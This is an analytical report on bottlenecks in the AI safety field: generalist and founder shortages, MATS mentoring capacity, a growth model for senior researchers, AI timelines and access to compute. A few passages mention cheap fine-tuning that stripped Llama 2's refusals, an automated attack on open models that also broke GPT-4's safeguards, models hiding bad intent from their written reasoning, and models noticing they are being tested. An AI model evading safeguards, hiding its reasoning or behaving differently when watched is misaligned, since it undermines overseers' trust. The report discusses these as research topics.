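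The two want different kinds of founders. Higher status would probably attract more people who are good at raising money and hiring. It would do much less to produce the founders the critic considers scarce, who have spent years thinking about what could go wrong with AI.

### The generalist shortage of 2026

By April 2026, Kairos and Constellation were arguing that the field's shortage of generalists had become worse than its shortage of researchers (Kairos, 2026). Kairos is a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups and runs training programmes, and Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley. After about 30 conversations with senior people across the field, they reported that research posts often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts drew hundreds of applications but often five or fewer from people who were competent, committed to the mission and familiar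 with AI safety.

They also counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with about 300 expected. Trainees are split in roughly the same proportion as jobs, since by their estimate the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists. The figures show a shortage only if a growing field needs more managers and organisers per researcher than it has now, and the example of the nonprofit suggests it does.

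The announcement also launched a programme to train generalists, so its organisers had a reason to stress the need. Salaries provide little support for their claim. Kairos advertises senior posts at up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, while METR offers researchers $250,000 to $450,000. Employers might be expected to pay good generalists more if they were much scarcer than researchers. But competition from AI companies pushes up researchers' pay, so the comparison is weak evidence.

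Some organisations don't notice a shortage. In interviews about operations hiring in 2026, the leader of a small, established research organisation said it wasn't one of their main problems, because they had filled their last difficult post through a referral. Across the interviews, organisations hired most often through personal connections. A well-connected organisation can therefore fill its posts without capable outsiders hearing about them, while a newer one with fewer contacts may look for months.

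### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders

According to Zurek, employers hiring senior operations staff want someone who is experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find juniors who are committed and seniors who aren't. The choice between them matters less for finance and legal work, where outsiders do well without knowing much about AI. It matters more for someone who runs a fellowship, because she has to judge which mentors and applicants are good.

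Several interviewees in 2026 thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years or decades to build. One organisation had hired a senior person from outside the field to manage its relations with other institutions, and was very pleased with the result. Apollo's People & Operations Manager, Joping Chai, also came from outside the field. According to the event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, Chai had worked at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division.

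A former organiser from Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn the field in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. He argued that an accountant can remain an accountant, but an outsider in a general role will expect promotion and will eventually have to make decisions about strategy. The employer must then either hold that person back or accept the risk of letting them make those decisions.

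Zurek thinks outside experience is hardest to find in field-building. She wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from people who organise effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist but are hard to find, since they have no common professional community and their job titles rarely include "fieldbuilding". Another reader still found the claim astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is over 130 years old and has chapters in every state. Unions, churches and voter registration campaigns have trained organisers for decades, and this reader estimated that tens of thousands of people work in such jobs across these movements.

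I think the second reader is right about a large part of the work. Someone who has run a network of local chapters knows how to recruit volunteers, train their leaders and keep a group going when its founder leaves, and a university AI safety group needs all of that. She wouldn't know which research fellowship deserves to expand, but a colleague could advise her on that while she learned. If such people exist and employers don't know where to look, a few good recruiters could ease the shortage much faster than a new training programme.

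### What nobody has counted

There is even less evidence on founders. Zurek guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. She knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that had published evidence of a shortage of promising founders. There might be plenty of potential founders but too little support for them, in which case encouraging more people to start organisations would only increase the number waiting for support.

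A shortage of leaders can also stay hidden. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a senior researcher may take over because somebody has to. The vacancy then disappears from the job boards, although the organisation has lost a good researcher and may be poorly led. Measuring the shortage would require asking leaders whether they would rather be doing something else.

### Incubators and the Generator Residency

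Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25, pairing researchers with entrepreneurs. Its earlier funding proposal on Manifund, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, set a target for at least 30% of the new organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Eleven organisations took part, so at least four would have had to raise that much to meet the target. Catalyze Impact later announced that several had received initial funding, which is encouraging but a much lower standard.

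Seldon Lab, which supports start-ups in San Francisco, reported in April 2026 that the companies in its first batch had raised over $10 million and made sales to Anthropic and xAI. This is good evidence that the start-ups can make something AI companies want. Whether their work makes AI safer depends on what they sold, which is the question Kidd's critic raised.

Research programmes produce founders too. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started AI safety organisations, and Apollo grew out of the programme. This fits the critic's view that good founders first learn the subject, though it may partly reflect how hard it is to get funding without a research background. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* describes a ten-week track for founders and general managers, which began in September 2026. The track accepts people without research experience, and some fellows can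 continue for another 6 to 12 months.

Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency alongside their April argument, bringing 27 generalists to Berkeley for the summer. Residents proposed their own projects or worked for somebody senior. Hajj built a management course and began testing it. Two others organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Another became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of his time recruiting.

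More than half of the residents worked on finding, training or placing other people. That is a sensible response to a shortage of staff, but the benefits take a long time to arrive. A resident who builds a better hiring database, for example, helps only after somebody hires from it and the new employee does useful work. The organisers hope that most of the residents who want jobs will have full-time posts within a year of the programme's end, so they won't have a final result until August 2027.

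Kairos has expanded without waiting for that result. It had three staff in January 2026 and twelve by about September, when it announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving and plans to reach 18 staff by the end of the year. With 18 staff, the grant comes to about $1.4 million a year per employee, though much of it is for events and student groups. Kairos also plans to open an incubator for non-technical projects in early 2027 because it thinks existing incubators serve their founders poorly.

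## Does a shortage of mentors limit how many researchers can be trained?

A research fellowship with enough money can pay for more desks and stipends within months, but each extra fellow also needs time from someone who already does good safety research. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcaster Jacob Haimes in February 2026 that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety. He also said that 275 people had applied to mentor in that summer's programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them.

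### What a mentor passes on

Research taste is harder to teach than skills a course can cover, such as training a model or reading a paper. It is the ability to spot a promising question, narrow it to a manageable project, and decide what to do next without constant guidance.

The graduate who planned 45 training runs would need a mentor's help several times. A mentor might tell her to start with one model size, because if the penalty has no effect there, she may not need the other 30 runs. When the model's written reasoning shows no bad intentions, the mentor would ask whether the model had stopped misbehaving or had only stopped writing about it. If the effect shows up in one run out of three after six weeks, somebody has to decide whether she should repeat the experiment or drop it. She could read general advice on all of this and still not know what to do next.

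Kidd has read a lot about how to develop research taste and found no solid method for teaching it. He thinks people mainly learn it by repeatedly forming hypotheses, testing them and seeing which fail. A good mentor helps them learn more from each attempt, though some doctoral students with absent supervisors learn it alone.

Mentors also provide references that employers believe. Employers who spoke to MATS gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trusted assessments from safety researchers they knew.

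### How MATS runs its fellowship

MATS relies on outside experts to choose mentors, and on mentors to choose fellows. For winter 2024–25, 12 advisers rated would-be mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, plus some who scored between 5 and 7 and worked in neglected areas. Fellowship applicants take tests and rank the mentors' research streams, while mentors rank the applicants. Some mentors also set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, for example, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research project.

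MATS's main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to its *Autumn 2026* cohort page, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, two or three hours a week is not unusual. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and tells fellows to debug their own code. Most fellows also meet a research manager every week.

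Fellows write a research plan partway through and present their work at the end. They can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of that earlier work. About 75% continue, according to a guide for applicants by MATS (2026). If 100 fellows do three months and 75 stay for another six, the extension accounts for 450 of the 750 months, or 60%. A mentor who agrees to supervise for one summer may therefore still be supervising the following spring.

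The table uses figures from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, and from MATS's account of how it selects mentors. It also uses figures from the plans for summer 2026 that Kidd described in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Cohort | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
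|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 50–60 | 120 | 2.0–2.4 |

In a fundraising appeal for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, or about $4.9 million for a cohort of 120. The figure is probably higher now, because MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of compute, and free housing and food for a 12-week cohort, though Kidd has said most fellows spent far less than an earlier compute allowance of $12,000. Either way, the cost is small for a funder that expects to give $1 billion in a year.

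The total hours of mentoring needed are small too. Suppose MATS runs three 12-week cohorts of 120 fellows a year, and three-quarters of the fellows stay for another 26 weeks. If each fellow gets an hour of mentoring a week, that makes 11,340 hours, or full-time work for about six people. Even if answering messages and reading draft papers triple the work, 19 people could do it. But the hours have to come from a small group of experienced researchers, each of whom can spare only a few.

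### From "iterators" to people who need no supervision

In 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety, partly to check the common claim that the field was mainly short of research leadership. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research, as Paul Christiano has done. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, run experiments. Amplifiers manage people.

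Iterators were in demand almost everywhere. Many interviewees said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". A small organisation usually forms around one connector's idea and has little use for a second. The claim about research leadership was partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed people skills more than new insights.

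A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews are good evidence of which jobs were open in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how many people the field needed to start new research directions and teach others to do the same.

John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in late 2025, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He too found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Since organisations couldn't spare the time to train anyone, they hired people who could work almost alone from the start. They preferred to have worked with a candidate already, or to hear about one from a colleague they trusted, because a bad hire would use up supervision they didn't have. (A few large organisations had a duller problem: they had room for more people, but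 internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.)

AI tools were making employers want even more experienced staff. Senior engineers could see when an AI system had written badly designed code and tell it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. When a reader asked how the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that AI companies still wanted iterators but expected AI to take over much of the iterators' work. As a result, the companies now looked for iterators with extremely good research taste.

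Teichman describes his report as a summary of impressions, and MATS benefits if people believe that fellowships are the best way to find staff. But other sources support his point about seniority. In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a website that analyses public job adverts from eight AI safety organisations, classes 6% of the posts as open to people early in their careers, while 46% have an explicitly senior title. Most of the other titles don't indicate seniority, and many jobs are never advertised publicly.

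### Are there too few mentors?

MATS's records don't show a simple shortage of mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned to take 80. It set its rating cut-offs for mentors partly to reach that number. The planned size of the programme therefore helped determine how many mentors it accepted, whereas one would expect the opposite if mentors were the limit.

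MATS still filled only 77 of the 80 places. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and it couldn't add enough others to make up the difference. Many other fellowships leave places unfilled too. With so many applicants, the most likely explanation is that mentors would rather leave a place empty than spend months on somebody they doubt. Adding mentors with the same standards would fill some of those places, because they would find people who suit them better, but lowering standards would fill some too. MATS's account of its selection doesn't include the most useful figure, which is the number of applicants who were good enough but missed out only because no suitable mentor had room.

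MATS received 275 mentor applications for summer 2026 after opening them to everyone for the first time, so the number partly reflects better advertising. But Kidd says at least 100 of the people he rejected, and perhaps 150, were good enough. He has been passing the names of such applicants to other programmes for two or three years.

Kidd could still be right about the bottleneck if mentors differ greatly in quality. In Kremer's model of production, a strong researcher gains most from a strong partner. A mentor with mediocre research taste can also hardly teach someone better taste. The 56th-best mentor might then be easy to find but add little, while another mentor as good as Ethan Perez would add a lot. But Kidd is also thinking of the supervision people need when they start a job after the fellowship.

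### The queue after training

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that once a fast-growing organisation reaches a certain size, the main question about a new hire is whether they are worth the extra management. He said managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and he believed one at Anthropic had 18. These employers had money and wanted to grow. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling, but they couldn't find enough people who could soon lead others.

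Fellowships and employers compete for the same senior people, but supervising a junior employee takes far more of their time than supervising a fellow. Suppose a research lead can spend six hours a week on supervision. A fellow needs one hour a week for three months, so the lead could train 24 fellows a year if no fellowships are extended. A junior employee needs two hours a week for, say, three years. The lead could supervise three employees at once, and on average one of those posts would open each year.

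Growth rates also suggest that more people are leaving training than the field can employ, although the figures are rough. At the 25% a year that Kidd estimates, a field of 3,000 people would gain 750 in a year, far fewer than the 2,000 or more fellows expected to finish in 2026. Some fellows are counted twice, since they often go from one programme to the next. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 alumni, includes 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another mentored research programme. The 25% estimate may also be out of date.

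If MATS doubled its number of mentors, the main effect would probably be more researchers waiting for jobs, unless the new mentors could also lead teams. MATS seems to hold a similar view. It launched its track for founders and managers because it thinks management and scaling increasingly hold organisations back.

### Getting more from each mentor

Research managers can take over some of a mentor's work. MATS introduced them in winter 2022–23 under the name Scholar Support. They keep projects on track and hear about problems that fellows wouldn't take to a mentor. MATS kept this support separate from evaluation because it is hard for fellows to admit they are lost to the person who will write their reference. If a mentor spends half of the weekly hour with each fellow on plans and progress, handing that half to a research manager would let the mentor take twice as many fellows.

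Research managers needn't be great researchers, but they are among the hardest people to find, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Kidd says this is because they need both research experience and skill with people. MATS has found its own among academics, data scientists and people from start-ups and consulting, a much larger pool than experienced safety researchers. But a research manager who can tell that a fellow is stuck may not be able to tell whether the fellow's research question is worth pursuing, so the mentor still has to judge that.

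Mentors can also supervise in groups. Anthropic's staff run a joint stream at MATS in which they pitch projects and fellows try them for about a week before choosing. Each project has a main mentor, sometimes with others who join meetings as needed, and some teams meet daily without any mentor. Groups could probably grow elsewhere too. If 55 mentors took an average of 3.2 fellows each, as mentors did in winter 2023–24, MATS could have about 175 fellows instead of 120. A mentor with five fellows on related projects can correct a shared mistake once for all of them, but has less time to notice mistakes that only one is making.

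Academics are the largest untapped source of mentors, since they already supervise students for years at a time. One MATS mentor who runs a university lab expects a postdoc or PhD student in the group to give the fellow feedback about once a week, which shares the work without hiring anyone. Kidd advises many people to stay in academia and finish a PhD, because fellows who arrive with research experience do much better at MATS. But an academic supervisor may know little about catastrophic risk. In the 2024 interviews, academics were also more interested in connecting current models to older ideas in AI than in problems specific to current models.

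AI companies have started their own fellowships. OpenAI is running a pilot from September 2026 to February 2027 in which outside researchers work with its staff. OpenAI researchers already mentor at MATS, so the pilot adds mentors only if the staff involved wouldn't otherwise have supervised someone there.

AI tools can explain a paper or find a bug at any hour, which leaves mentors more time to teach judgement. The tools seem less useful for teaching judgement themselves. The juniors in Teichman's interviews accepted bad code because they couldn't see what was wrong with it, and they would have the same trouble spotting a chatbot's bad advice about which experiment to run. Employers also want a reference from a researcher they know, which an AI tutor can't yet provide.

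### What alumni go on to do

MATS's figure of 80% of alumni working in AI safety covers people who took part before 2025. Its website now gives 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. The newer figure may be lower only because it includes people who have had less time to find a job. "Working in AI safety" includes independent researchers who live on grants, so the 80% figure doesn't show that employers had jobs for that many alumni.

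Other fellowships may do less well. MATS is better known than most, lasts longer with its extension, and can choose from far more applicants. A short remote course that takes people who are merely curious about AI safety would probably lose more of them. It might still change more careers, since few of its participants would have entered the field without it.

MATS, by contrast, chooses people who need little training. In 2024 its staff wrote that picking applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. Kidd says the programme looks for people it can turn into research leads fastest, rather than those who would gain the most from it. Many of the people it selects might have become safety researchers anyway.

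The number of researchers MATS adds depends heavily on how many participants would have entered the field without it. If 60% of a 120-person cohort would have done so and 80% do with the programme, MATS adds 24 researchers, at about $204,000 each. If only 30% would have entered without it, MATS adds 60, at about $82,000 each. MATS could improve its estimate by checking how many applicants who narrowly missed a place now work in AI safety.

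## Can senior researchers be trained before they are needed?

Someone who joins a fellowship in January 2027 could publish her first safety research that year. She probably won't be ready to choose a team's research direction or supervise newcomers before 2029. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI systems can do the same work.

### From newcomer to research lead

Fellows often produce something useful within a year. In the extension phase after one MATS programme in 2024, 75% of the 36 fellows published results, though a forum post or a codebase counted. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Most of them were doing independent research or a PhD, and only 6% of the cohort had joined a technical safety organisation.

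A later survey of MATS alumni, in the third quarter of 2025, gives some idea of the delay. Of the 30 respondents from the seventh cohort, 22 had published something since the programme, compared with 12 of the 33 from the newer eighth cohort. People with good news are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares are probably lower.

Independence takes longer to develop and is harder to observe. In Teichman's interviews for MATS, employers said three-month projects were often too short to show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

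The traditional way to learn independent research is a doctorate. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, people who received US doctorates in the field in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 8.3 years from their bachelor's degree. Their median age at the end was 30.8, and many of them had still never led a team.

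Some well-known people in AI safety were much quicker. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, collects accounts of how several of them entered the field. Neel Nanda finished his undergraduate degree in 2020, nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, and spent a year on three safety internships instead. He thinks the first had almost no impact, but the second, at DeepMind, was valuable mainly because it showed him that AI safety was a realistic career. He didn't discover that interpretability suited him until his next job, at Anthropic. By July 2025, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, he was 26 and leading Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He got that post because the previous lead stepped down a few months after Nanda joined.

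Marius Hobbhahn's route looks even faster, but he had four years of training in a closely related subject before he moved into AI safety. His CV lists a master's in machine learning and a PhD that he started in 2020. He received a $30,103 grant for safety research in July 2022, according to the grant record *Marius Hobbhahn*. He joined MATS that winter and co-founded Apollo Research in May 2023, ten months after the grant. By 2025, less than three years after he joined, MATS was listing him as a mentor.

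These careers are a biased sample, because Bergal chose people who had succeeded. Nanda credits luck, and says that someone who enters a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people, for reasons that have little to do with ability. That will be harder for a newcomer in 2027, who will be joining a field of a few thousand people. Fellows are also rarely complete beginners. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 60% of respondents already had a master's degree or a PhD.

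A strong person who already has the technical skills probably needs two to five years to go from entering AI safety to leading a research agenda. Someone who does a PhD first needs about eight years from the end of their first degree.

### How fast senior researchers can multiply

Senior researchers train the next generation of senior researchers, so their number can compound. A simple model needs four quantities:

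- k is the number of juniors each senior researcher trains per year
- s is the share of those juniors who stay and become senior
- τ (tau) is the number of years that takes
- g is the growth rate of the number of senior researchers

The people who become senior this year started training τ years ago, when there were fewer seniors to teach them. If the number of seniors grows steadily at rate g, there were e^(−gτ) times as many then as there are now. Each of them trained k juniors, of whom a share s stayed, so:

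g = s·k·e^(−gτ)

The number of seniors doubles every 0.69/g years. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI safety.

| k | s | τ | g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 years | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 years | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 years | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |

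At a rate of 0.30, the number of senior researchers grows by about 35% a year. Halving the training time raises growth slightly more than doubling the number of trainees does, and it doesn't require twice as many junior jobs.

How soon a new programme would help depends on how long training takes, not on the growth rate. If training takes four years, everyone who will be senior by the end of 2027 started by the end of 2023, and a funder who doubles the number of trainees today won't see any extra senior researchers until the end of 2030.

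The model also leaves out senior people who quit, experienced people who arrive from other fields, and the large differences in quality between mentors. Its inputs are hard to define, too. Nanda has mentored about 50 people in four years, or more than 12 a year, but most of that was short-term supervision. Seven of the 50 now do important work at frontier AI companies, and several more work in government. Counting everyone he mentored gives a higher k and a lower s than counting only those he trained for years.

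The most serious omission is the number of jobs. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports that many branches of engineering produce five to ten new doctorates for every faculty post. When the number of posts is fixed, training twice as many people halves the share who get one, so s·k stays the same and the extra training adds no professors. AI safety has more money for new posts than most university departments, but the shortage of managers could similarly limit how many it can create.

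Past growth doesn't show which row of the table is closest to reality. Growth from the roughly 300 people that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2022 to the 1,100 counted in 2025 gives a g of about 0.43, but those figures include both newcomers and people who arrived with experience. If the number of senior researchers had grown at 0.30 over the same three years, it would have risen about 2.5 times while the whole field grew 3.7 times, and each senior researcher would have roughly 50% more people to guide than in 2022.

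### Which training pays off in time

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

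The median leader surveyed for the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave an even chance that AI could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033. Those jobs include physical work such as construction, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The leaders also answered nine months before METR's estimate. Most of them would probably now expect AI to replace researchers before 2033, but that date is still useful as a slower scenario.

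| Started in 2027 | When it pays off | If AI overtakes top researchers in late 2027 | If that happens in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current senior researchers do more research themselves | Immediately | Useful all year | Useful, but fewer people can take over later |
| Hiring a machine-learning expert from outside the field | Within about a year | Useful only if they learn fast | Several years of senior work |
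| Three-month fellowship with a six-month extension | From about autumn | A few months of supervised work | Two to four years of senior work |
| PhD begun in autumn | Degree in mid-2033 | Almost nothing | Some research as a student |
| Outreach to school pupils | 2030s | Almost nothing | Little senior work, some junior work |

Even the slower scenario leaves little time for new senior researchers to train others. If training takes four years, people who start in January 2027 become senior in 2031, and the juniors they then train become senior in 2035. If it takes two years, those juniors become senior in 2031.

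Forecasts can also move by more than a year while somebody is still in training. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Even under the group's most aggressive model in August, the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November had less than a 4% chance of happening.

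### Should the field recruit experienced people instead?

If time is so short, perhaps the field should stop training juniors and recruit people who already have most of the skills. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends a milder version, that student groups prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. One commenter on Bergal's article went further and guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability.

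Someone replied that many newcomers, including some undergraduates, do useful work in under a year. Another reader thought that very little of the field's impact came from research, and that explaining the situation to policymakers and the public mattered more. The first commenter accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications. The argument is strongest against junior technical researchers, the people most fellowships train.

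Recruiting experienced people works best when their old field is close to the new one. Hobbhahn already knew machine learning, so a grant and a fellowship were enough. Some evidence from universities suggests that larger moves are harder. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are less likely to get in, and those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. These results apply only loosely to senior engineers, because the applicants were early in their careers, but they suggest that safety organisations should pair experienced recruits with established safety researchers. Doing so would use some of the mentoring time that recruiting experienced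 people was supposed to save.

Programmes for experienced people are still small. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the MATS Residency, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months of independent research and takes up to 30 people a year. Anthropic offers established technical leaders placements of six weeks to six months, and M3 is a new fellowship for senior security professionals. The next application window for the MATS Residency opens in March 2027, so it will bring in few people before the end of the year. Organisations that take the 2027 forecast seriously would do better to hire experienced people directly.

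Recruitment also takes people away from other useful work. A commenter on Bergal's article had met dozens of people in fields such as public health who felt pressure to move into AI whatever their skills. Another replied that two doctors who had moved from public health were doing exceptional work on AI risks. Both could be right, since a field can gain from a few well-chosen recruits even if moving into it is bad advice for everyone else.

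### Why uncertain timelines favour some training

The case for continuing to train people doesn't require confidence that AI will arrive late. Suppose two newcomers take up a quarter of a mentor's research time in 2027, and one of them stays. If AI overtakes human researchers at the end of that year, the newcomer's work is worth a tenth of a year of the mentor's own research. If it happens in 2033, the newcomer's work is worth two such years in total. With p as the probability of the early date, mentoring is worth its cost if:

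0.1p + 2(1 − p) > 0.25

This holds for any p below about 92%. If safety work matters five times as much in the 2027 scenario, because so few people are ready to do it, the threshold falls to 70%. These inputs are all guesses, but refusing to train anyone would make sense only to somebody who was very sure of the 2027 date or thought work in that scenario was far more important.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) divides the work similarly. It says it is plausible that people who can already do good research should focus on short timelines, while funders, whose money takes time to use well, have more influence if fully automated AI research arrives around 2035. A foundation could therefore pay for fellowships while asking a few of the best mentors to supervise less and do more research.

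Another argument for training is that late safety work may matter most, because researchers will be able to study the most dangerous systems. This supports training newcomers only if they will be ready in time. Under the 2027 forecast, a fellow who finishes in October might run experiments during the most important months, but she wouldn't decide which ones to run.

A deliberate slowdown in AI development would make training much more valuable. Lifland and his co-authors want the whole industry to pause. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns, and that OpenAI has called for a slower pace without committing to details. A two-year pause would give some people who start in 2027 time to become senior before development resumed. People who campaign for a pause therefore have good reason to support fellowships,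 even if they expect AI to overtake researchers in 2027 without a pause.

### Training people to direct AI researchers

Fellowships could also change what they teach. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed for MATS expected that people who can start new research directions would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work of running experiments. Fellows could practise by giving AI agents a research question, checking their results and deciding what the agents should try next.

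AI agents might shorten training. If research taste comes from repeated attempts, as Kidd believes, a fellow whose agents run experiments overnight can make many more attempts in a year. Cutting the training time τ from four years to two would reduce the doubling time in the model from 2.3 years to 1.6. There is no good evidence yet that training has become this much faster, and a fellow who can't tell when an agent's result is wrong may learn little from more results.

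The skill may not stay valuable for long either. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to match METR's estimate, it implied that AI had probably reached the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This result comes from a model, not from testing AI systems, but if it is roughly right, fellows who learn to make ordinary research decisions will be competing with AI from the start. The commenter who worried about newcomers lagging behind also expected that someone managing a group of AI agents could lose that job to another agent if they didn't know enough about AI safety.

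Fellowships should therefore spend less time on running routine experiments and more on judging whether an experiment tests the danger it is meant to and whether an AI system's report of the result is honest. People will need to make those judgements for as long as they have reason to distrust the AI systems doing the research, even if the systems are better at research than people are.

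## How far does access to computing power limit safety research?

The graduate who planned 45 training runs on small models could probably afford them. Suppose each run takes ten hours on eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. One run would cost $240 and all 45 would cost $10,800, less than half of the $24,000 in compute that MATS offers each fellow. Repeating the 45 runs on a large model, with each run using 512 chips for two weeks, would cost about $23 million.

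### What different kinds of research cost

The table uses the same assumed rental price.

| Kind of research | Example | Compute cost | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A year's work on a proof | Almost nothing | A salary |
| Work on small open models | 45 short training runs | $10,800 | Published weights |
| Training experiments on large models | Three two-week runs on 512 chips | $1.5 million | Engineers who can run large training jobs |
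| Studies of an unreleased model | An 11-week assessment inside a company | The company supplies it | The company's permission |

Cheap experiments can still matter. The Center for AI Safety lists a project in which researchers retrained Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars so that it refused less than 1% of harmful instructions. This showed that anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its safeguards. In another listed project, researchers developed an automated attack on small open models and found that it also bypassed the safeguards of closed ones, including GPT-4.

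Other questions need a more capable model. For example, researchers can't study how a model behaves when it works out that it is being tested if the model is too small to work that out. They can sometimes train a small model to imitate the behaviour they worry about, but then they have to argue that the imitation resembles the real thing.

Outsiders who study unreleased models spend most of their money on staff. METR's review of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 drew on about 11 weeks of internal data. The review cost about $830,000 if five people worked on it full-time for 11 weeks at the middle of METR's advertised salary range, with salaries doubled, as is usual, to cover other costs. Many funders could pay that, but METR also needed access that only Anthropic could grant.

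### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. These are rough medians, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Safety researchers get a small part of this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026. If research and development used 60% of Anthropic's end-of-2025 total, a 6% share of that would equal about 43,000 H100s.

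University researchers have far less. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a paper from November 2026, cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The survey covered AI researchers in general, so safety researchers with philanthropic grants may be better off. According to the same paper, universities with the most research activity supplied about 71% of the users of shared US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Even large public programmes can therefore do little for a researcher at a small college who has never used a supercomputer.

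Nonprofits mostly rent chips with grant money or borrow them. CAIS's free cluster has 256 A100s, an older chip about a third as fast as an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to roughly 80 H100s. Anthropic's safety researchers would have had about 500 times as much on the estimate above. The cluster has a support team and has contributed to dozens of papers, but CAIS at one point closed applications, explaining on its form that limited capacity meant places were primarily for professors. It later accepted new outside users only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. A smaller scheme, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers compute and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, plus grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work there in person and takes about three months to review applications.

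Government institutes can draw on national supercomputers. Britain's Isambard-AI, for example, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to the H100, though the AI Security Institute has to share them with other British researchers. The institute's bigger advantage over a university is that companies have let it test models before release.

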